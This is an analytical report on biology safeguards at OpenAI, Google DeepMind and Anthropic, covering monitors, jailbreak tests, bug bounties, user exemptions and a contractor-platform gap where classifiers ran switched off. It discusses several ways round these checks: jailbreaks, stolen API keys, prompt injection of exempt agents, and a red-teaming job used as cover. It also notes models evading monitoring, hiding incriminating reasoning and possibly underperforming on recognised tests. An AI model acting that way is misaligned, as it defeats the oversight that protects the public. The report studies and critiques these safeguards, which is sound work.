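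FAR.AI found ChatGPT agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested both systems. OpenAI does not report how many findings the center made in either.

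### GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the biology safeguards in two sentences. OpenAI treated the model as High, as it had GPT-5.2 Thinking, and applied the safeguards described in the GPT-5 card. The GPT-5.4 card reports no new biology test of the refusals, the monitor or account enforcement. The monitor results in the GPT-5 card come from ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI had published them nearly eight months before GPT-5.4.

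OpenAI acknowledges in the same card that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were more capable in biology than GPT-5. Even if the monitor's recall doesn't fall as the models improve, each answer it misses is likely to be more useful to an attacker.

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI introduced a harder jailbreak test in which simulated attackers adapt to the model's answers over a long conversation. GPT-5.2 did far better on it than GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better than GPT-5.2. The test covers harmful requests in general, so these gains don't show whether the models improved on biology in particular.

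OpenAI was giving more attention to cybersecurity by this point. It had treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, and GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose model to get the protections for that level. These included a fast topic filter followed by a reasoning monitor, the same design OpenAI used for biology. OpenAI published new results on GPT-5.4's refusals in cybersecurity but not in biology.

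GPT-5.3-Codex also shows why coding products need biology safeguards. On OpenAI's test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored above the experts' 80% if refusals count as correct, and below it if they count as wrong. Training GPT-5.3-Codex for programming had evidently not removed its knowledge of biology, which anyone who got past its refusals could have used.

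Twelve days after GPT-5.4, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini and rated it below High in biology. It cited the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues as compelling evidence that GPT-5 had never reached the High threshold. GPT-5.4 mini was about as capable as GPT-5, so it didn't reach the threshold either. OpenAI still gave GPT-5.4 mini its full safety training for biology, but doesn't mention the monitor or account checks, which had both covered the small version of GPT-5 seven months earlier.

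The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit, so it is weak evidence for removing a safeguard. If refusals count as successes, GPT-5.4 mini also scored higher than GPT-5 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. However, OpenAI kept the High designation for its stronger models.

### GPT-5.5, its Pro version and the bug bounty

OpenAI widened its coverage again on 5 May 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of its Instant models (the fast ones that answer most everyday questions) that it treated as High in biology. This closed a gap from August 2025, when OpenAI left the fast GPT-5 models off its list of models covered by the monitor.

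GPT-5.5 also came in a Pro version, which used more computation for each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) treats the ordinary model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, as the GPT-5 card had done. OpenAI tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computation could change the risk or the safeguards needed.

That practice is easier to justify for the monitor than for the model's refusals. The monitor checks the finished text, regardless of how much computation produced it, so its results should carry over well. Refusal rates are less certain to carry over, because Pro works on several attempts at an answer in parallel and may not refuse exactly as often as a single attempt would. The extra computation can also improve an answer, so a harmful answer that the safeguards miss could do more damage.

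OpenAI updated the card on 24 April to describe the safeguards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in the API. It had started a biology bug bounty for GPT-5.5 on the day it published the card, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes GPT-5.5 system card detailing safety testing*. The programme offered outside researchers cash for getting past the model's biology restrictions.

OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT agent was open to researchers whom it invited or whose applications it accepted. They had to use a single jailbreak method to get the model to answer a series of increasingly demanding questions. This is a good way to look for universal jailbreaks, but a bounty that opens on launch day can't support the decision to launch. It is useful afterwards if OpenAI fixes what the researchers find. Outsiders could judge its usefulness only if OpenAI published counts of attempts, successes and repairs, as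 it did for GPT-5's red-teaming.

### New layers in GPT-5.6

The biggest changes since ChatGPT agent came with GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three High for biology. The company had never before given that rating to the smaller models in a family, and four months earlier it had rated GPT-5.4 mini below High.

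Sol and Terra have activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer before it is complete. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, says the system pauses the answer for a separate check, which either blocks it or lets it continue. Like Anthropic's linear probe, a classifier built for Sol may not work on Terra or on a later model. Luna has no activation classifier because OpenAI matched the safeguards to what each model can do.

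NeuralTrust also reports that the two-stage monitor still checks every conversation. In its summary, OpenAI says only that the monitor scans "certain conversations". Both descriptions may be right, since the topic filter can check every conversation and pass only some to the reasoning monitor.

OpenAI has also added automated systems to catch attackers who spread their requests over several conversations. These systems look for dangerous patterns that no single exchange would reveal. In 2025, its main evidence against this kind of attack was the one-hour quiz.

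OpenAI largely kept its 2025 threat model but began to prepare for models that could help experts create new threats. It wrote four scenarios, consulted independent experts about them, and turned them into six harmless stand-in tasks. When red teamers attempted the tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts. OpenAI calls this an early result and is still adding prompts. The 93.5% can't be compared with the 80% calculated above, because the prompts differ and more of the safeguards may have contributed.

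OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one of its reference chips for about 80 years. This figure measures effort and would be more informative alongside the number of jailbreaks found. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it continued testing during that preview, after the system card was published.

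In an outside test of the model's own refusals, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems on this test refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

The comparison is unfair to Sol, however, because the best systems combine refusals with outside filters, and OpenAI had switched off its biology filters for SecureBio's assessment. If a monitor with 80% recall had checked the 34% of high-risk prompts that Sol didn't refuse, the full system would have stopped about 93% of high-risk prompts. The 80% figure dates from 2025, and the estimate assumes that the monitor does as well on the prompts Sol answers as on others. Safe-completions may also lower Sol's score if the test counts a vague, harmless answer as a failure to refuse. Even so, the 34% that Sol didn't refuse shows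 how much OpenAI depends on its filters.

In August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. Its *GPT-5.6 August Update* keeps the High designation and states that the company applied the same safeguards as in July. The coding product Codex stayed on the July versions, so for a time each name referred to one model in ChatGPT and another in Codex. The monitor can cover both versions without changes, but an activation classifier may need adjusting even for an update like this.

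### GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, OpenAI concentrated on the model's own resistance to jailbreaks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test with a fixed set of jailbreak attempts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Other AI models wrote these attempts after OpenAI told them to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Astra refused far more of them than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol did.

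That comparison favours Astra, because the attackers had practised on its predecessors. OpenAI partly corrected for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapt during a conversation. Those attackers were quite different from the ones in its training, so this result is better evidence that the improvement will carry over to new attacks. Both tests measure only the refusal layer, because OpenAI ran them without the monitors. OpenAI also replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

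OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company considers potentially high-risk. In 2025, account checks could lead to a ban but could not change how the model answered. OpenAI can now restrict the model's answers instead of banning someone who looks suspicious but may be a legitimate scientist. This depends on OpenAI flagging the right people, which is harder with new accounts because they have no history to judge.

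Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating there. This bears on FAR.AI's warning about relying on the model's reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, though those tests examined the model's own misbehaviour and did not involve biology. A monitor that uses the reasoning to work out what a request is for could become less reliable. One that reads the final answer should be largely unaffected, since a dangerous answer must contain dangerous information to be useful.

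OpenAI documented its next releases in appendices to the Astra card. It added one for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and another a week later for dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra.

### What outsiders can check

AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices, criticised the ChatGPT agent card because outsiders cannot verify its key claims about safeguards and security. The criticism is fair. OpenAI claimed that with its safeguards, users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model", but the public evidence is a summary of an internal report and results on test questions that outsiders cannot see.

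The security claims are even harder to check. OpenAI lists general methods, such as access control and monitoring, but doesn't name a standard that its security meets. It repeated almost the same paragraph in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 cards. Google at least cited a RAND level for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and Anthropic published a description of its ASL-3 controls. The Astra card is still OpenAI's own account of its security, but it is more specific and describes encryption for saved copies of the model and stricter isolation. OpenAI introduced these measures because of Astra's hacking abilities, and they should make the model harder to steal for any purpose.

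OpenAI answered criticism of its safeguards better than criticism of its security. For GPT-5, it published the number of attempts as well as successes, and it disclosed an attack that got past every layer of its safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed its new threat scenarios to selected outsiders, and SecureBio published its own report, including the unflattering 66% figure. That report is a better check than a summary in OpenAI's system card because OpenAI didn't choose what went into it.

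OpenAI keeps the full safeguards report behind each decision internal. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi complained that OpenAI's system cards leave out much of what Anthropic's contain. OpenAI could let the UK AI Security Institute measure the monitor's recall on a secret set of prompts and publish the figure for each new model without revealing the prompts.

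## Google DeepMind's mitigations from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to Gemini 4

Google kept its biology mitigations on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither model reached the alert threshold that had prompted them for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It is unclear from Google's documents whether it kept every mitigation, because its descriptions became shorter and vaguer after Deep Think.

Google assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks together and gives one verdict for all four. These were its verdicts for the three models:

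| Model | Published | Alert threshold | CCL | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Reached | Undecided at launch, later judged not reached | Added |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Not reached | Not reached | Kept |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Not reached | Not reached | Kept |

### How Google tested Deep Think

Google ran its full set of tests on Deep Think because the model differed so much from earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models. It ran them without the new mitigations, so the results show the model's capabilities but not how much of them users could access.

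The first tests were multiple-choice questions from three outside collections, covering virology, laboratory biology and knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Google treats a low score as reassuring, but a high score is harder to interpret because an attacker would need this knowledge and much more. Deep Think scored higher than any earlier Gemini model on all three.

Google's specialists then graded the model's written answers to open-ended questions. Some were questions a layperson might ask, and others would challenge someone with a PhD and years of experience. Google's own questions left out chemistry, which outside testers covered. Deep Think often gave more detailed answers than earlier models had given to the same prompts, but it did not consistently help with every difficult step.

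Google also asked the 15 experts behind the alert finding to estimate how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with Deep Think, and how much time the model would save. It published neither estimate, so readers can't tell how close the experts thought the model was to the CCL.

### What Google described and what it only named

Google listed five mitigations for Deep Think: threat modelling, "model-level and system-level interventions", usage monitoring, account enforcement and red teaming of the mitigations. Threat modelling and red teaming help Google design and test its protections, but they don't stop an attacker by themselves.

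Google gave the most detail about its two-tier monitoring, in which people check what an automated system flags. Google uses what it learns from this monitoring to improve its "realtime" mitigations, which implies that some mitigations also act during the conversation, but it doesn't explain what they are. It also mentions rate limits, which restrict how much one person can use the model, without giving the limits.

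The Deep Think card contains no figures on how well these mitigations worked. Google reported only that its red teams continually tested them, including against universal jailbreaks. Google also wrote a safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch, but did not publish it.

Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests. Its score for following instructions while remaining safe was 9.9% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google doesn't connect this to the CBRN mitigations, and the test covered safety in general.

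### Gemini 3 Pro and a different threshold

In August, Google had left open whether Deep Think had reached the CCL. Three and a half months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that "subsequent analysis confirmed" that it had not. Google gives no details of the analysis. It had changed the definition of the CCL in the meantime, and it doesn't specify which definition it used.

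The old definition concerned a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, dated 22 September 2025, extended it to actors with medium resources and replaced ability with "additional expected harm at severe scale", which depends on both an attack's likelihood and its severity. A model that explains a difficult step very well might therefore add little expected harm if the people it helps would fail at a later step.

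Google considers this a better measure of real-world danger, and it may be right, but the change makes the two models' results hard to compare. In the published results, Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than Deep Think on the laboratory biology questions and about the same on virology troubleshooting, yet it did not reach the alert threshold, as Deep Think had. Google doesn't report whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old threshold.

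The red teaming was more structured this time. Experts divided each attack scenario into stages and compared the model's help at each stage with a summary of what someone could find online. They found minimal uplift in all four domains. In biology, the model mainly saved time by gathering public information efficiently, but it left out details an attacker would need.

Outside testers of chemical and biological risks found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for people with technical training but was of minimal and sometimes negative value to people with less training. This is reassuring about novices, but less so about trained people with little money, who also fit Google's description of a low-resourced actor. Other outside testers rated the model's potential for radiological and nuclear misuse "moderate", the second of four grades.

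Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised laboratory trial run by Panoplia Laboratories and partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The description matches the trial of novices that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. That trial tested Gemini 2.5 Pro among other models, so it is only indirect evidence about Gemini 3 Pro.

Google ran its full CBRN tests on an earlier, similar version of Gemini 3 Pro. It compared that version's general abilities with the final version's, found no material change, and ran limited extra CBRN tests on the final version as a precaution.

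### Which mitigations Google kept

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind wrote that it would "continue to take a precautionary approach and deploy mitigations in this domain", so biology mitigations remained in place even though the model was below the alert threshold.

The Gemini 3 Pro report doesn't specify which guardrails Google used. Google wrote that they "may include" filters on users' queries, fine-tuning and processing of inputs. The report doesn't mention the two-tier monitoring, account enforcement or rate limits that Google had listed for Deep Think. Google may well have kept them all, since it would have had little reason to dismantle a working monitoring system, but the report doesn't confirm this.

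Google explained more clearly what its guardrails should block. An answer breaks the rules if it helps with an attack "in a concrete way", and is acceptable if it is abstract, generic or easily found in a textbook. This resembles OpenAI's distinction between high-risk and low-risk dual use. But Google's only worked examples concern cybersecurity, so a biologist could not use them to predict which laboratory questions Gemini would answer.

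### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Flash models

Google ran a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, even though it had built the model from Gemini 3 Pro. It ran the CBRN tests in Deep Think mode, which uses more computation for each answer. This was sensible because the strongest setting is the most likely to reach a threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports the CBRN result in a few sentences. Google had called Gemini 3 Pro's information "accurate and occasionally actionable". It called the new model's information "highly accurate and actionable", but judged that the instructions still weren't novel or complete enough at critical stages. The change in wording suggests that the new model was closer to the threshold, but the card has no CBRN scores to show how much closer.

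Google again kept its mitigations and referred readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for details. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticizes Google for publishing only a quick summary of the tests it ran. The criticism applies even more to the mitigations, because readers can't learn from a November report whether Google changed anything for a stronger model in February.

Google relies on what it calls a safety buffer. If a model is below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the CCL. This works only if the gap between the two levels is larger than the progress Google makes between tests. Deep Think raised doubt about the buffer because, when the model first triggered the alert, Google could not rule out that it had reached the CCL. Google's later analysis found that the buffer had been large enough, but for some months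 the company could not be sure.

Google provides less evidence about its cheaper Flash models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to safety evaluation, but this doesn't establish that Flash-Lite has the same biology mitigations. The Framework doesn't require a full assessment of models behind the frontier, although Google may check whether one is needed.

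### What the Framework requires before release

Google was not obliged to keep the mitigations on Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under its Framework, a model that hasn't reached a specified critical capability level (CCL) poses an acceptable risk without further measures. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying mitigations before a model reaches a CCL as part of its standard approach to development. Because this is a practice rather than a requirement, Google could remove the biology mitigations from a model below the thresholds without breaking its own rules.

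The requirements become stricter once a model reaches a level. In version 3.1, published in April 2026, they are:

| CBRN finding | What Google must do before public release |
|---|---|
| Below both levels | Nothing further |
| Tracked Capability Level reached | Apply safeguards, assess the remaining risk and get internal approval |
| CCL reached | The same, with a safety case |

A safety case for biology could draw on evidence such as refusal rates, resistance to jailbreaks, the size of the release and past attempts at misuse. Google's governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate. The Framework does not require outside review or commit Google to publishing the safety case. If a model that has reached a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share information with governments.

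SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that version 3.0 also required safety case reviews for large internal rollouts of models at certain CCLs. Version 3.1 doesn't require these reviews for biology, because Google believes background checks and access restrictions are enough to prevent misuse by staff. Google can therefore use a model at the CBRN CCL internally without a safety case for that risk.

Version 3.1 raised the recommended security for a model at the CBRN CCL. The new standard, "Security Level 2+", starts from the RAND level that Google cited for Deep Think and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Google can still accept weaker security, for example if it matches what other companies use for similar models.

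Google may skip the capability assessment when it releases a model privately to a few trusted testers, provided that its governance body would accept the risk even if the model had reached a CCL.

### When a new version gets the full tests

Google counts two releases as versions of the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. Only a new model automatically gets a full assessment.

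In April, Google loosened its rule for reassessing later model versions. It had said in the Gemini 3 Pro report that it would reassess any later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Under version 3.1, it must do so only if it also believes that the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google could therefore skip the CBRN tests for a version that is much better at programming, which is reasonable if the model's biology capabilities haven't changed.

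Google reused earlier results for the final version of Gemini 3 Pro but fully evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did significantly better on general tests of reasoning.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first gave it only to vetted cybersecurity specialists. It restricted access because of the model's hacking abilities, not its biological capabilities. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google designed Argon to refuse requests that could help develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Google also gave the US government early access. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google planned to give access next to paid API customers and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, and to keep adjusting the guardrails before the wider release.

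Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 12 pages to CBRN capabilities, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. Google assessed Argon separately against the CCL and the new Tracked Capability Level, and independent testers also examined it.

The report also has separate sections on how well the safeguards cover CBRN requests and how well they withstand chemical and biological jailbreaks. The Deep Think card and the Gemini 3 Pro report each covered the testing of mitigations in one paragraph. Account enforcement and post-launch monitoring, which the Gemini 3 Pro report left out, again have their own section.

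thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, writes that Google's summary of the results "cannot rule out various thresholds". That remark doesn't settle whether Argon reached the CBRN alert threshold or the CCL, since Google has thresholds for several other risks and Gemini models had been at the cybersecurity alert threshold since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The answer determines whether Argon's biology safeguards are a precaution, as they were for its two predecessors, or a condition of release.

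Argon is also much more likely than earlier models to recognise when it is being tested, according to thezvi, who thinks it is unclear how much this affects the results. A model that recognises a biology test could deliberately do badly and appear less dangerous than it is. Google ran automated checks for this with Gemini 3 Pro and found no examples. For Argon, Google covers the problem in a dedicated part of the CBRN assessment.

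### Apps, developer tools and cloud services

People can reach the same Gemini model through several products, and a protection in one may not exist in another. Deep Think's model card doesn't list where the model was available, though Google took its general benchmark scores from the Gemini app. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card lists the Gemini app, Google AI Studio, the Gemini API, Vertex AI (Google's cloud service for businesses), the programming tool Antigravity and NotebookLM. According to thezvi, Google plans to offer Argon through outlets including the app, the API, AI Studio, Antigravity, Google's AI Mode and Gemini for business.

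Filters, monitoring and account bans run outside the model, so a list of the products where a model is available doesn't show which of these safeguards each product has. None of the documents for Deep Think, Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro provides this information. For example, someone using Gemini through another company's app might have no Google account to disable. OpenAI faced the same problem with GPT-5 and at least described a partial solution.

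The Framework treats any release outside Google as an external deployment and lets Google consider the size of a release, but it doesn't require separate tests for the app and the API.

### How much Google discloses

Google disclosed much less than Anthropic in 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, counted 122 pages in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, including 36 on frontier risks, plus a separate 25-page report on the ASL-3 safeguards. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had 20 pages in total.

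The companies' reports differ as much in content as in page count. Anthropic published block rates and the results of its bug bounties, and OpenAI published error rates for both stages of its monitor. Google DeepMind says in *Frontier Safety* that its safety reports contain "full results" and mitigation plans. The Gemini 3 Pro report gives scores for the multiple-choice questions, but only verbal summaries of the CBRN red teaming and no measurements of the safeguards.

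Google said it withheld Deep Think's threat models to prevent misuse. That is fair, but the reason doesn't apply to a filter's catch rate, which would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon. Anthropic had the same concern but still published a redacted safeguards report.

Google also had a policy of writing one detailed technical report for each model family and shorter cards for individual releases. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) set out this policy a few weeks after Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, which critics called a breach of its public commitments. The policy avoids repetition when a family changes little, but it works badly for safeguards if the models become more capable between reports.

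Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promised more information than earlier cards, to help developers build "robust and responsible" products. The additions it named covered training data, distribution and intended uses.

The Argon report is a clear improvement in length, at 217 pages alongside a 14-page card. thezvi welcomed the length but found many scores impossible to interpret. He also accused Google of switching the comparison between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that Argon always came out ahead, which he found clearest in the results on flattery of users.

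Google's outside testing of Gemini 3 Pro is hard to judge because Google didn't name the testers. In his review of the model's documents, thezvi objected that this meant nobody could ask them whether they agreed with Google's account. By contrast, OpenAI had named several of its outside testers in its system cards.

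## Users and traffic exempted from the safeguards or missed by them

Anthropic vetted several groups of users and exempted them from the biology classifiers on its protected models. It also mistakenly left the classifiers off for about 50,000 contractors for eleven months.

### Deliberate exemptions at Anthropic

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said its staff vet a customer for an exemption by checking whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protects its information. Information security matters because anyone who steals an exempt customer's API key, the code that identifies the customer's software to Anthropic, can use the exemption.

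Anthropic said that by February 2026, one major life sciences company, which it didn't name, could use up to 10,000 exemptions. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for US government work, runs without a classifier requirement on two classified Amazon networks, AWS Secret and AWS Top Secret. All other exemptions together covered a few hundred users.

Anthropic set no limit on the number of Claude Gov users and is willing to serve any authorised person for whom it has capacity. It notes that millions of people hold a Secret or Top Secret clearance. Presumably far fewer can reach the model, because users also need access to an isolated network from a location that meets the government's security standards. Anthropic relies on the government's vetting, which is probably far more thorough than anything a software company could do, though it can't rule out a malicious insider.

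Until 19 November 2025, an exemption for a large organisation covered the whole organisation. Since then, Anthropic has granted exemptions to individual employees who can show that they need one, though it still reviews the whole organisation's security. If a drug company has 60,000 employees and 2,000 of them work on pathogens, the new rule leaves attackers 2,000 exempt accounts to steal instead of 60,000. In the same month, Anthropic began assessing whether an organisation's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. It withheld some details for public safety, so outsiders can't judge how strict that assessment is.

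Anthropic considers it unlikely, "though not implausible", that an attacker would exploit an exemption by posing as a legitimate customer or stealing a key from one. To prevent this, Anthropic monitors how exempt customers use Claude, sets security requirements for them, and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys, including on criminal markets. It expects to grant more exemptions over time and accepts that its vetting will have to improve.

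According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against its customers' own systems. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

An attacker might not need the key to use an exempt customer's model. If the customer runs Claude as an agent that browses the web, hidden instructions in a web page can hijack the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The attacker would then have a model without classifiers working for them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic rates meaningful help with a biological weapon by this route as extremely unlikely. One of Anthropic's arguments is that hijacked agents would provide free computing for ordinary work, which many people would like to have, yet nobody is known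 to have built a significant operation of this kind. This is decent evidence against large-scale hijacking but weaker evidence against an attack on a single exempt laboratory, although that attacker would probably have to keep the hijack going for weeks.

An exemption can also become riskier as models improve. When Anthropic exempts a laboratory, the risk depends on what a thief or rogue employee could get from the models available at the time. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel weapons. By June, it believed that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams, and life sciences companies employ many experts. Approving a company to use a 2025 model without classifiers is therefore not enough reason to give it a 2026 model on the same terms.

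As Anthropic later described them, its November 2025 changes concern which people and organisations qualify for an exemption and do not address which models they get. A sensible rule would tie each exemption to a named model and require a new review before extending it to a more capable one. The review could be short for a small update and much more demanding for a model like Mythos 5.

### Trusted access for scientists

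Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted scientists looser safeguards. They need these most with Fable 5, because Anthropic designed even the August 2026 classifier to trigger on dual-use research, which makes up much of the work of virologists and toxicologists. Anthropic announced another access programme with Fable 5.1 in September.

Organisations get access to Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, by invitation through Project Glasswing, according to ai.rud.is. Glasswing is a collaboration to secure critical software, so an invitation suggests that Anthropic trusts an organisation with cybersecurity work but doesn't show that anyone has checked how the organisation would handle dangerous biology.

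OpenAI planned to keep blocking weaponization even for the vetted users in its trusted access programme. This design is more cautious in that respect than the exemptions Anthropic described in February, under which the classifiers don't restrict a user's output. Someone who stole a trusted OpenAI account would still have to get past the monitor to obtain help with a weapon, while someone who stole an exempt Anthropic account would face only Claude's own refusals and Anthropic's monitoring of the account. OpenAI's approach depends on the monitor distinguishing weaponization from dual-use research, and the two can look very similar.

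Google has so far used vetted access mainly for cybersecurity, as with the first release of Gemini 4 Argon. That doesn't help a biologist whose legitimate questions Gemini refuses to answer.

### The contractors Anthropic exempted by mistake

AI companies train their models partly on feedback from people who talk to a model, compare its answers and rate them. Some of Anthropic's feedback comes from outside vendors, whose contractors use separate human feedback platforms.

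Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on any traffic through these platforms from the classifiers' launch in May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its risk report of 14 August 2026, which covers the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the fullest account. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

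A flag intended only for internal use caused the gap. It switched off both blocking and logging, so the system did not record suspicious exchanges or send them to reviewers. If the flag had switched off only blocking, reviewers would have seen flagged conversations from the contractor platforms, and someone would probably have asked why they weren't being blocked. Because logging was also off, staff could find dangerous conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts.

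The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Anthropic admits that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the attackers the original classifiers were mainly designed to stop. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with Claude rather than just rate a fixed set of answers.

In a footnote, Anthropic adds that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a role would have hidden the attacker's intent well, because red teamers are expected to ask dangerous questions.

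The accidental exemption covered five times as many people as the life sciences company's maximum. It was still open in November 2025, when Anthropic tightened its deliberate exemptions and required employees of large drug companies to show a need for unrestricted answers. By then, the accidental exemption had given tens of thousands of contractors unrestricted answers for six months.

In a footnote to its February 2026 report, Anthropic had already written that if its output classifiers went down and Claude answered harmful questions as a result, this would be somewhat like a period when a universal jailbreak was available, "although worse". It expected such events to be rare. It forecast that a publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five. On the contractor platforms, the classifiers were off every day for about eleven months. The comparison isn't exact,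 because only contractors could use this gap and anyone could use a public jailbreak, but the gap was still far outside what Anthropic had planned for.

### What Anthropic found in the transcripts

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during the affected period for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. The remaining 62 came from neither source.

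Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. The Next Web reports that they found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The small number of unexplained transcripts is reassuring, because a check of every message should have flagged far more than 62 if many contractors had been trying to get help with weapons. The most important case is a single careful attacker, which the review is much less able to rule out.

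Red teaming is the weakest part of the review, because Anthropic had identified it as the role an attacker would want. If staff drew their 30 transcripts from the 378 and found nothing wrong, roughly one in ten of the 378, or more than 30 transcripts, could still have been concerning. Even reading all 378 might not show whether a red teamer was honest, since an honest one and a dishonest one could type the same words.

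Sonnet 5 also checked users' questions rather than Claude's answers, so someone who disguised a dangerous question as an innocent one might have escaped notice even if the answer was plainly dangerous. Anthropic's live classifiers read Claude's answers for this reason.

The argument from short conversations is also fairly weak. Anthropic's main worry is an attacker who comes back to the model dozens of times, and that attacker could start a new conversation each time. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so they had plenty of opportunity to do this. It would be more useful to know how many of them returned repeatedly to the same risky subject.

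### The revised February rating

Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, rated the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic changed the rating to low. The Next Web quotes its explanation that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

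The correction also undermines another of Anthropic's February findings, that the company met the standard for known weapons that it recommends to the whole industry. The argument for that finding covered jailbreaks, stolen weights and exempt customers, but not the contractors. In their normal work, some contractors could have got what an attacker wants from a universal jailbreak.

The size of the change is hard to interpret because Anthropic has no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low", as thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He also thinks the need for a correction suggests there may be other mistakes. Anthropic has likewise said that finding the gap makes it think similar unknown problems are more likely.

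Another failure described in the August report supports that view. Anthropic had built filters to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data. thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that it misconfigured the filters and that they failed to remove the transcripts for several generations of models "without anyone noticing". This failure did not involve biology, but in both cases Anthropic believed a protection was working and had no check that would have shown otherwise.

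### Why system cards could not reveal the gap

Anthropic published system cards for several protected models during those eleven months, including Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Readers could not have found the contractor gap from these cards, because it involved one particular way of accessing the models and would not have changed the test results in the cards.

The flag had switched off logging, so the card writers also had no record of the fault, and careful proofreading could not have revealed it. The changelog of the Opus 4.6 card shows that Anthropic corrected the card twice within days of its release, fixing details as small as capital letters in footnotes and a benchmark score that was off by 0.1 percentage points.

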